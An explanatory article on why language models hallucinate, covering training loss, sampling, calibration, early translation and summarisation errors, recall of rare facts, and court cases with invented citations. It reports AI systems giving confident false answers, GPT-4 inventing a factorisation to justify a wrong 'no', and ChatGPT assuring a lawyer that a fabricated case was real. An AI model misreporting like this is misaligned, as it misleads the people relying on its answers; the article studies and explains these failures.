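# Three kinds of hallucination in language models: factual, contextual and instruction-following errors, and how training produces them

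## How language models are trained, and three ways their text goes wrong

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Companies and research groups train these models on trillions of words, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Most of what these chatbots write is correct, but some of it is false, some contradicts a document the user supplied, and some doesn't follow the user's instructions. When such text is fluent and confident, researchers call it hallucination, a word they borrowed from psychology, where it means perceiving something that isn't there. They disagree about which errors the word covers. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) uses it only for plausible but false statements, while *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also includes departures from supplied text and from the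 user's instructions.

Broadly defined, "hallucination" covers factual errors, contextual errors and instruction-following errors. All three result from the way language models are trained, and much about them is hard to understand without some idea of how that training works.

### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model receives as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as eight letters. This is probably part of why DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds the name contains, answered 2 or 3 every time. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the name letter by letter first and correctly counts one D.

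The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens so far, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. The software picks one of these, adds it to the phrase and runs the network again on the longer phrase. The model answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a probable next token, and once "Charles" is in place, "Darwin" is even more probable. Unless the system has a search tool, it doesn't look up the answer. Whatever the model can recall about Darwin is stored in its weights, the numbers inside the network that are set during training.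 Researchers call information stored this way parametric memory.

The software still has to choose a token. Always taking the most probable one is called greedy decoding, but Jurafsky and Martin note that the resulting text is generic and repetitive. Developers usually prefer sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Plain sampling can produce strange sentences, because the many odd tokens at the bottom of the list are each very unlikely but together come up often enough to matter. Developers can reduce this problem with a setting called temperature, a number by which the software divides all the scores before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 44% to 59%. At 0.1 it reaches 95%, which is close to greedy decoding.

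Because of sampling, the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the date was known, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A lower temperature would have made the three answers agree, but it would not have given the model the correct date.

### What the loss measures

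The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text and compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually comes next. The measure of how badly it did is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

T is the number of predictions, and p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. A lower loss is better. If the training page reads "So long and thanks for all" and the model gave "all" a probability of 44%, the loss at the last step is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the model had given "all" 90%, the loss would be about 0.11. If the page had continued with "that", which got only 8%, the loss would be about 2.53. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts all the weights to lower the average loss, and repeats this over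 the whole collection.

The formula contains only the probability of the next token, so it has no term for whether a sentence is true. OpenAI points out that the sentences also have no labels marking them as true or false. Jurafsky and Martin write that the training algorithms have no way to enforce truth.

A language model still learns facts during training, because they help it predict text. If its weights encode that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*, it will give her name a high probability wherever a page mentions the book's author, which lowers its loss. This works well as long as the pages are plentiful and mostly correct.

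Suppose that only ten pages in the collection mention the year a certain pump manufacturer started business. Seven give the correct year, 1968, and three give 1986, because someone swapped two digits and others copied the mistake. If each year is one token, the average loss over the ten pages is lowest, at about 0.61, when the model gives 1968 a probability of 70% and 1986 a probability of 30%. A model that put 99% on the correct year would do worse, with an average loss of about 1.39. These numbers would be the same if 1986 were the correct year, because the loss depends on what people wrote and how often they wrote it, not on whether it is true. *PretrainRL* (2026) identifies the uneven frequency of facts in training text as a primary source of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues prove that fitting a model to text can produce errors even when every sentence in the text is true, so cleaner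 text would only partly solve the problem.

### From text predictor to assistant

Huang and colleagues call a model fresh from pretraining a completion machine. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since many web pages are lists of questions. Post-training teaches it to answer them. Post-training covers several steps, which Jurafsky and Martin count as separate stages, but the two-way split into pretraining and post-training is common, and Kalai and colleagues use it.

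Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model on them with the same cross-entropy loss as before, so the model learns to imitate the responses, including any mistakes in them. Next, people compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer, and further training makes the preferred kind more probable. This is often done by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards those with higher rewards. Human preferences favour accurate responses only as far as the people giving them have checked the facts. In a tutorial for power engineers, *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a variant in which an automatic verifier replaces human preference and scores each response against a known correct result. This rewards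 correctness directly, but only for tasks such as mathematics or code where a program can do the checking, and few verifiers exist for obscure facts such as the year a pump manufacturer was founded.

Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens of post-training, or about one for every 130 tokens of pretraining. The gap in training time is smaller, at about 47 days of base training and 9 of post-training for the largest model, partly because Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training step several times with different settings. The stages also overlap somewhat, since the later part of base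 training included some instruction data. Given these proportions, most of what such a model can recall must still come from pretraining, and post-training mainly changes what the model does with it.

Developers now also train models to decline to answer some questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, lists "instruction following with abstention" among the skills the largest model was trained on in reinforcement learning.

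### A warranty and three kinds of error

Suppose a user pastes a pump's 18-month warranty into a chatbot and asks how long the cover lasts. The user asks for a one-sentence answer based only on the document. "The cover lasts 18 months" is a good reply.

"The cover lasts 24 months" is a contextual error, which is a statement that contradicts the material supplied with the request or is not supported by it. A checker needs only the document to catch it. It would still be a contextual error even if the manufacturer had misprinted the warranty and really offered 24 months, because the user asked what was in the document. Researchers call a reply grounded when the material it was meant to rely on supports it, so this reply is not grounded.

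A reply that gives the 18 months correctly but runs to three paragraphs, all accurate and drawn from the warranty, is an instruction-following error because the user asked for one sentence. A reply that drafts a letter to the manufacturer claiming a repair is also an instruction-following error, because it performs a different task. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of hallucination detection, distinguishes between doing the wrong task and breaking a requirement, but in both cases the reply doesn't match the request.

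The next day the user asks, with no document attached, when the manufacturer started business. The chatbot answers 1974, but the right year is 1968, and 1974 appears on none of the ten pages. This is a factual error, a false statement about the world. Factual errors usually come from parametric memory, and this one did. A checker can't use the warranty to catch it and has to look up the founding year elsewhere.

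Some replies are harder to classify. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the warranty, and the summary adds that the cover passes to any new owner of the pump. The manufacturer allows this, but the warranty has no such clause. The added sentence is true, but it is a contextual error because a summary should contain only what is in its source. Xu and colleagues count unsupported information as hallucination only in tasks that demand strict adherence to the supplied text. The same sentence would have been useful if the user had asked for everything worth knowing about the cover.

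The chatbot might instead answer the original request, for one sentence from the document alone, by saying that pumps of this type usually carry a two-year warranty. That answer comes from memory. It is a contextual error because it conflicts with the 18 months in the document, and also an instruction-following error because the user had ruled out other sources. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the cause in its definition of a context inconsistency, which it describes as a case where the model relies on parametric knowledge and disregards or contradicts the context. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, consider only whether the claim conflicts with the supplied text or lacks support in it. Their definition is easier to apply, because if the chatbot had answered "18 months"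 from memory, no reader could have told where the answer came from or had any reason to complain.

Liu and colleagues also treat each kind of error as a separate yes-or-no question, because one response can contain several. They used AI models to judge other models' responses and found that skill at detecting one kind doesn't carry over to another. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad responses caught and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing scores 50%. A cheap judge called jev scored 82.5% on contextual errors, level with the much more expensive GPT-6 Sol. On instruction-following errors, jev scored only 61.8% and GPT-6 Sol scored 78.9%. The test items for the two kinds came from different datasets, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, a team with a good checker for contextual errors would be unwise to assume that it also catches instruction-following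 errors.

### Abstention and calibration

A chatbot asked for the founding year can give the right year, give a wrong one, or abstain, which means replying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to name a year. If the warranty didn't state a cover period, the only grounded reply would be to abstain by saying that the document doesn't give one.

OpenAI considers errors worse than abstentions. Few people would disagree when the question is about a single founding year, but a model that always abstained would be useless, even though it would never make a factual error. Users want an answer when it is likely to be right and an abstention when it isn't, so the model's probabilities have to match how often its answers are correct.

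This property is called calibration. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it can give each day of the year a probability of 1 in 365 and be perfectly calibrated, but a date sampled from those probabilities will be wrong 364 times in 365. The text will read "10 September", with no sign of how unlikely that date was to be right. Calibration makes it possible to know when the model should abstain, but doesn't make it abstain.

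Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models because, as in the example of the ten pages about the pump manufacturer, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. This also means that a model will give a very high probability to a mistake that everyone has copied. Post-training can undo some of this calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning. In autumn 2026, Liu and colleagues asked two GPT-6 models to judge other models' text and collected probabilities along with the verdicts. Both models were still overconfident, as they were right less often than their stated confidence implied.

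## Translations and summaries that departed from their source, 2017–2020

Before chatbots, a neural network that wrote text was usually built for one task, such as translating German into English or turning a table of statistics into a match report. Developers trained it on pairs, each made up of a source and a reference, which is a text that a person had written to go with that source. The network's encoder converted the source into numbers, and its decoder wrote the output word by word, using those numbers and the words it had already written. The loss was the same as for a language model, except that each word's probability also depended on the source.

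When researchers began counting contextual errors in such texts, they found far more than the usual quality scores had suggested.

### Basketball reports and German sentences

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, paired about 4,900 reports on professional basketball games with the statistics for each game, which averaged 628 entries. They trained several networks to write such reports, all of them able to copy numbers from the table. The generated reports were fluent, but one describes the Utah Jazz beating the Houston Rockets in Salt Lake City and then credits the Rockets with a victory "in front of their home crowd". Wiseman and colleagues used the word "hallucinates" for this, and suggested that the network produced the phrase because it was likely to appear in a basketball report.

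To count errors, Wiseman and colleagues built a second program that picks claims out of a report, such as the Miami Heat scoring 95 points, and looks them up in the table. Only 47% of the claims from the weakest network matched the table, and 71% of those from the best. A simple program that filled numbers into fixed sentences scored 99%. The journalists' reports scored 92%, presumably in part because the checker made mistakes. These figures are as first published, and *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) reports that Wiseman and colleagues later corrected a fault in the dataset and that the scoring code had a bug. But human raters saw a similar gap, finding an average of between 1.2 and 2.3 contradicted facts per sentence from the networks, against 0.7 from the journalists.

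In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) used "hallucination" for translations "completely untethered" from the source. (Later papers usually cite this work as Lee et al.) They could produce such translations by adding a single token to a German sentence. They first had the network translate the unaltered sentence, and set the sentence aside if the translation was poor. Then they inserted the token and had the network translate again. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it had almost no words in common with the first.

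According to *Hallucination*, a set of online notes on the paper, the researchers could make translations depart from their source for 73% of the sentences in a test set by inserting tokens, under greedy decoding. The figure fell to 48% with beam search, which carries several partial translations forward and picks the best at the end. For a very small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, it was about 15%. Because the researchers tried many insertions for each sentence, the percentages show how easy it was to find a harmful one and are little guide to how often translations went wrong in ordinary use. Training on sentences with inserted tokens helped a lot, but mainly against the kinds of insertion the network had seen in training.

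### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC news articles, four written by neural networks and one by the BBC's journalists. Three trained annotators marked any words that the article didn't support. Even counting only the words that all three marked, between 73% and 79% of each network's summaries contained a hallucination, as did 77% of the journalists' summaries.

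The annotators sorted the errors into two types. One type, the intrinsic error, misrepresents something in the source. For example, one article was about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and expected to face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One network's summary began with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan, London and the office of mayor, but nothing in it indicates that Khan had been mayor. The usual definition has since become a little stricter. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) defines an intrinsic error as one that directly contradicts the source, as when an article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations and the summary says it exceeded them.

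An extrinsic error adds something that a reader can't verify from the source. Another network called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", although the name Nigel doesn't appear in the article. A third placed the election in 2016. This was also an extrinsic error because the article doesn't give the year, but the year was correct, and the journalist's summary included it too. Maynez and colleagues thought such true additions were acceptable if they improved the summary, but researchers had no consensus on this.

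Annotators checked the networks' summaries against Wikipedia and Google and found that over 90% of the extrinsic errors were false. Maynez and colleagues left the journalists' summaries out of this check because they presumed them to be factual. The totals were similar, at 77% for the journalists and 73% to 79% for the networks, but the journalists' additions were far more accurate because they were mostly adding things they knew.

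### References with facts that the source lacked

Journalists' habits also contributed to the problem. In the BBC dataset, each "summary" was the article's introductory sentence, where journalists often put facts that they didn't repeat further down. Other datasets had the same flaw, which researchers call source–reference divergence. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) examined a collection that pairs tables of biographical data with short descriptions of the same people. It found that 62% of the descriptions included information missing from the table.

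One of their examples is the drummer Michael Dahlquist. The table gives his dates and occupation, but the reference text adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm. Nothing in the table points to Silkworm, but predicting it still lowers the loss. The network can learn from many such examples that descriptions of drummers go on to name a band. It will therefore tend to name one when given a new drummer's table, and the name has to come from somewhere other than the table.

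*Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) made the amount of hallucination an adjustable setting. The method labels each training example by how much of its reference text lacks support in the source, so a user can later request a high or low level. Higher settings produced more unsupported content, as one would expect if networks learn to add it from their references.

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, tested the effect of mismatched training data by adding 21,000 wrongly paired sentences to 160,000 good ones. Some networks were trained on the same few English sentences, each repeatedly paired with different, unrelated German sentences. One of these networks translated a remark about an unpleasant situation as a fluent sentence about a football player's victory. Other networks were trained on the same few German sentences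 paired with many different English ones, and they tended to repeat phrases in loops. According to the notes in *Hallucination*, scores on ordinary test sentences hardly changed, so a developer watching only those scores could easily have missed the damage.

Errors in the journalists' reference summaries can't be the whole explanation, because only 7% of those summaries had intrinsic errors in the study by Maynez and colleagues, compared with 17% to 20% of the networks' summaries.

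### When the source has too little influence

A decoder predicts each word from the source and the text it has written so far. If the source is unlike anything in the training data, the encoder's representation of it may be of little use, but the text so far still makes some words much more likely than others. The output then stays fluent but departs from the source.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English translation networks on medical texts. Hallucinations made up 1% to 2% of their translations of new medical texts, but 33% to 35% of their translations of legal and computing texts, film subtitles and the Koran. One network translated a Koran verse that tells believers not to listen to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines." "Do not" is a reasonable start to a translation of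 the verse, but in medical texts those words are usually followed by something different from what the verse says.

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) gives more direct evidence by estimating how much each source word contributes to the output. The experimenters provoked hallucinations by putting a meaningless token at the start of the translation, and found that the source words contributed little to the hallucinated output.

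It was still unclear why adding one word to a familiar sentence could also cause a hallucination. Agarwal and colleagues suspected that the decoder was unstable, but their attempts at a remedy based on that idea were inconclusive. Raunak and colleagues proposed memorisation instead. They trained ten networks on different random subsets of the data, and called a sentence memorised if networks translated it much better when it had been in their training set. Then they put common words at the start of the 100 most memorised sentences and of 100 others. At least one insertion caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences and in one of the others. The size of the gap depends on how memorisation is measured, and with the crudest measure, an exact match to the reference, it shrank to 8 against 4. The results are still consistent with the idea that a network that has memorised a translation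 has learned little else that would help it translate the sentence once the wording changes.

### Exposure bias

During training, the decoder predicts each word of the reference from the reference's own earlier words. In use there is no reference, so it predicts each word from those it has already generated, some of them wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A decoder trained only on correct preceding words may rely too heavily on the preceding words in use.

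Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that their network gave to a correct translation and to a random sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar texts, the network gave clearly higher probabilities to the correct translation only for the first few words. After that, the probabilities were similar. So if the network starts on the wrong sentence, the later words are unlikely to make that sentence less probable relative to the correct one.

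They then continued the training with a method that avoids the mismatch, minimum risk training. The network writes several translations ỹ of a source x, and training lowers the average error, or risk:

R = Σ P(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y)

P is the probability the network gives to each of its translations, rescaled so that the probabilities add to one. Δ measures how far that translation is from the reference y. The network now trains on its own output, including translations that begin badly. Hallucinations on unfamiliar texts fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the network and from 33% to 26% in another.

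The drop is modest, and some of it may come from scoring whole sentences instead of single words. Wang and Sennrich say exposure bias is only partially to blame, and mention other researchers who thought its role was overstated. A wider beam search had reduced hallucinations in the experiments with inserted tokens, but in theirs it raised them from 27% to 39%, because the search was more likely to keep translations with bad starts beyond the first few words.

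### Why word overlap missed the errors

Developers mostly judged these systems with BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and short phrases an output shares with the reference. In an example from Dhingra and colleagues, a false sentence placing Dahlquist in "the California band Grateful Dead" gets a BLEU score of 0.79 because it shares "drummer in the" and "band" with the reference. That is higher than the 0.73 for a correct sentence calling him a drummer from Seattle, Washington. Wiseman and colleagues had already found the same problem on a larger scale. Their fixed-sentence program had a BLEU score of about 7, although 99% of its claims were correct, while their best network had 14.

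Dhingra and colleagues' own score, PARENT, also gives credit for phrases that the table supports, and it ranks the two sentences correctly. For summaries, researchers used existing classifiers trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, meaning that someone who accepts the first should also accept the second. Maynez and colleagues ran one on their summaries, and its scores had a correlation of 0.43 with annotators' judgements of faithfulness, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for ROUGE was at most 0.20. When they used the classifier to choose among the four networks' summaries of each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were free of hallucinations, compared with 26.9% for the best single network.

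Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) had less success with existing training data in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. On their test set, models trained on standard entailment and fact-checking examples reached a balanced accuracy of about 52%, barely better than guessing. A model trained on news sentences that a program had altered, by swapping names, numbers or pronouns or by adding or removing a "not", reached 74%. The summaries mostly paraphrased single sentences, so the errors were often one wrong name or number, which is probably harder for a general classifier to detect than an invented person.

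A system can pass an entailment check by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails. Maynez and colleagues therefore advised using these checks alongside a score like ROUGE.

### What has changed with large models

Divergence, at least in its original form, matters less than it did, because chatbots don't learn to summarise mainly from news articles whose opening sentences were removed and used as targets. Pretraining has also made the details that models add more likely to be true. An early sign of this came in the 2020 human evaluation by Maynez and colleagues, where 35% of the summaries from the only pretrained network were faithful or at least factual, against 25% to 27% for the others. But the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning can still contain facts that the model couldn't get from its pretraining or the prompt.

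Exposure bias has only partly gone away. Every model still has to continue from its own earlier words when it generates text, but pretraining and supervised fine-tuning still train it to continue from correct ones. Reinforcement learning, like minimum risk training, trains it on its own output.

Language models still tend towards likely wording even when the source is short and clear. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) discusses the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, as people usually do for short distances, although the car has to be there. On 500 questions in which a tempting association conflicts with a practical constraint, a Gemini model got 3.6% wrong, a GPT model 8.8%, a Claude model 16.2% and a DeepSeek model 36.4%. Error rates in everyday use should be lower, because these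 questions were written to cause mistakes. Hu and colleagues also asked models which of two similar scientists matched a description that included one fact ruling out the more obvious choice. Models often chose wrongly even when they could answer a separate question about that fact, so lack of knowledge can't explain all of these errors.

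## Questions answered from memory, 2019–2026

A translation system always has a source sentence to work from, but a chatbot asked when a pump manufacturer started business has only the question and its weights. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested how much models could recall from their weights by giving them sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". The best model, Google's BERT, ranked the right word first for about 32% of the facts in the largest test set. BERT had learned these facts while training to fill gaps in text, not to answer questions. It ranked some word first in every gap, even when it had not learned the fact.

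### How weights hold a fact

A Transformer passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which works on one position at a time. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the feed-forward step as a sum:

FF(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the text at that position. Each kᵢ is a pattern the layer has learned to respond to, and x · kᵢ measures how well the text matches it. The function f shrinks poor matches towards zero. Each vᵢ is a list of numbers that makes some next tokens more probable, and the layer adds it in proportion to the match. This sum always produces a result, whereas a database returns nothing when a record is missing.

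Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model recalls a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they scrambled the name in a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". Then they restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought "Seattle" back. States in the middle layers at the last token of the name had a large effect. They could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing the feed-forward weights in one such layer. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that this kind of tracing hardly predicted which layer was best to edit, so a fact is probably not stored in a single place.

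A model's weights can also hold only a limited amount of knowledge. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies. The models stored about two bits of knowledge per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about one bit when each fact appeared 100 times.

### Facts that few pages mention

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measured how recall depends on the amount of relevant text in the training data. The researchers searched several models' training data for documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

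The rare questions do not seem to have been harder in themselves, since people who had the relevant article in front of them did best on those questions. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model after deleting the relevant documents for some questions. Its accuracy dropped on questions that had previously had many documents, which is good evidence that the documents themselves matter.

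Larger models didn't help much with obscure facts at the time. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects ranked by their Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-J (six billion weights) scored 16% and a far larger GPT-3 model scored 19%. Letting a model look up the answer helped with these questions, but sometimes made answers about well-known subjects worse when the search returned a misleading page. Kalai and colleagues later derived a mathematical lower bound on errors from the rarity of facts.

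Many of these numbers are now out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, a Stanford study published on 2 November, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and compared its value at the end of September 2026 with the original effect. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained. Of the findings, 44% had expired and another 34% had weakened. Hallucination in niche domains is among those that weakened, so obscurity still causes errors, though fewer than before.

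### Falsehoods that many pages repeat

A model can also be wrong because the text it learned from is wrong. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people would answer with a common misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. A truthful answer is that you get broken glass, but plenty of text mentions seven years of bad luck. "I don't know" also counted as truthful. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a person answered 94% truthfully.

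TruthfulQA found that larger models were less truthful in most of the model families it tested. The largest GPT-J model scored 17 percentage points lower than a model about a sixtieth of its size. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with similar wording, so the wording wasn't the problem. A larger model fits its training text more closely, including the superstitions in it. However, the researchers had discarded many draft questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, so its 58% truthfulness score is a poor guide to how often it repeated misconceptions in everyday use.

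This trend didn't last, because training data also contains plenty of text that debunks the same myths. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described the pretrained model as only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, but much better after post-training. Post-training can teach a model which of two familiar answers to give, but it helps less when all the training text repeats the same mistake, as it might about the pump manufacturer. High scores on TruthfulQA are also hard to interpret now, since its questions have been public since 2021 and are probably in training data.

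### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but had trouble naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues called this problem *The Reversal Curse*. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it gave a correct name 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent from the same pairs and asked for the celebrity, it was correct only 33% of the time.

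The celebrities are much better known than their parents, which could account for some of the gap. To rule this out, Berglund and colleagues invented people and trained GPT-3 on sentences about them. After training on descriptions followed by names, the model completed a description with the right name 97% of the time, but it almost never produced the description when given the name.

The training loss explains the reversal curse. If a page reads "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", training makes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" more probable after "Tom Cruise's mother is". The loss doesn't reward the model for predicting "Tom Cruise" after his mother's name unless another page puts them in that order. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can read the fact in either direction. Queen and Zou list the reversal curse among the effects that have weakened but still exist, along with difficulty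 on two-hop questions, in which a model has to recall one fact in order to look for a second.

### A wrong start that later text defends

Wang and Sennrich's translation networks had trouble recovering once they had started on the wrong sentence. Zhang, Press and colleagues found something similar in chatbots (*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, 2023). They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions, which asked whether a number was prime, whether a US senator with certain characteristics had ever existed, or whether a series of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began over 95% of their answers with "yes" or "no", before working through the problem.

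The models answered first, then had to produce reasoning that fit the answer. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 said no and explained that it equals 13 times 745. In fact, 9677 is prime, and 13 times 745 is 9685. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 separately whether 9677 is divisible by 13, it correctly said no. Across the three types of question, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false explanations as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%. So the models produced most of these explanations because a justification is the most likely text to follow a "no", not because they lacked the relevant knowledge.

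Prompting the models to reason step by step before answering removed many of the errors. Reasoning models now do this by default, which should make the original form of the problem rarer. An early mistake in the reasoning can still cause errors in later steps, but the model may correct it before giving an answer.

### Facts a model knows but sometimes misses

A model that gives the correct founding year a probability of 90% will get it wrong about one time in ten under plain sampling. A model can also recall a fact in one question and miss it in another. Hu and colleagues tested this with questions about pairs of similar scientists. Asked whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi did *not* formulate special relativity, for example, a model may answer Einstein. The models had no web search. In the version of the test that relied most on recall, they got between 2.5% and 37.2% of 2,925 questions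 wrong, depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

Most tests ask each question once and report an average, which hides occasional misses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind on 24 November, tests consistency with 544 easy questions in families of four closely related ones. Every family began with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. That question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to miss. Under the strictest score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all the related questions correctly every time.

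The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the strictest score they averaged 85.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Small error rates add up quickly, so a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time if its misses were independent. The weakest models did much worse, and the lowest of 12 representative ones scored 18.6%.

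These results are only indirect evidence about memory. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, in questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with text questions. But the exam does show that a leading model can have an ability and still fail to use it on a given try, and a user who asks only once can't tell whether that has happened.

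### Invented cases, references and packages

Citations are a hard test of recall. A model learns the general form of a legal citation from thousands of examples, but any particular case may appear in only a few documents. When the model can't recall the details of a case, it can still produce a plausible name, court and year.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over a knee injury filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers $5,000 and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The case is the best known of its kind, but eDiscovery Today (2025) points to a ruling eight days earlier on fake citations submitted by a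 person without a lawyer.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About two thirds were American in October, when Vaquill, a software vendor, reviewed the list. Most involve people representing themselves. The database includes only court decisions that deal with hallucinated material, so it omits invented citations that judges didn't notice or didn't write about.

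New cases have become less frequent this year. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The latest figures will probably rise, because the database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and Robert's article, which suggests some older decisions are added late. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

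Professionals still make these mistakes. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. People can rely on a language model without choosing to use one. In one recent English case, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a precedent that didn't exist. It came from an AI answer that appeared during a web search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

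Consultants have had similar trouble. Deloitte Australia refunded part of the roughly 440,000 Australian dollars it charged for a government review after readers found made-up academic references and an invented quotation in it (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). In June 2026, a KPMG report on AI was found to have the same problem (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*).

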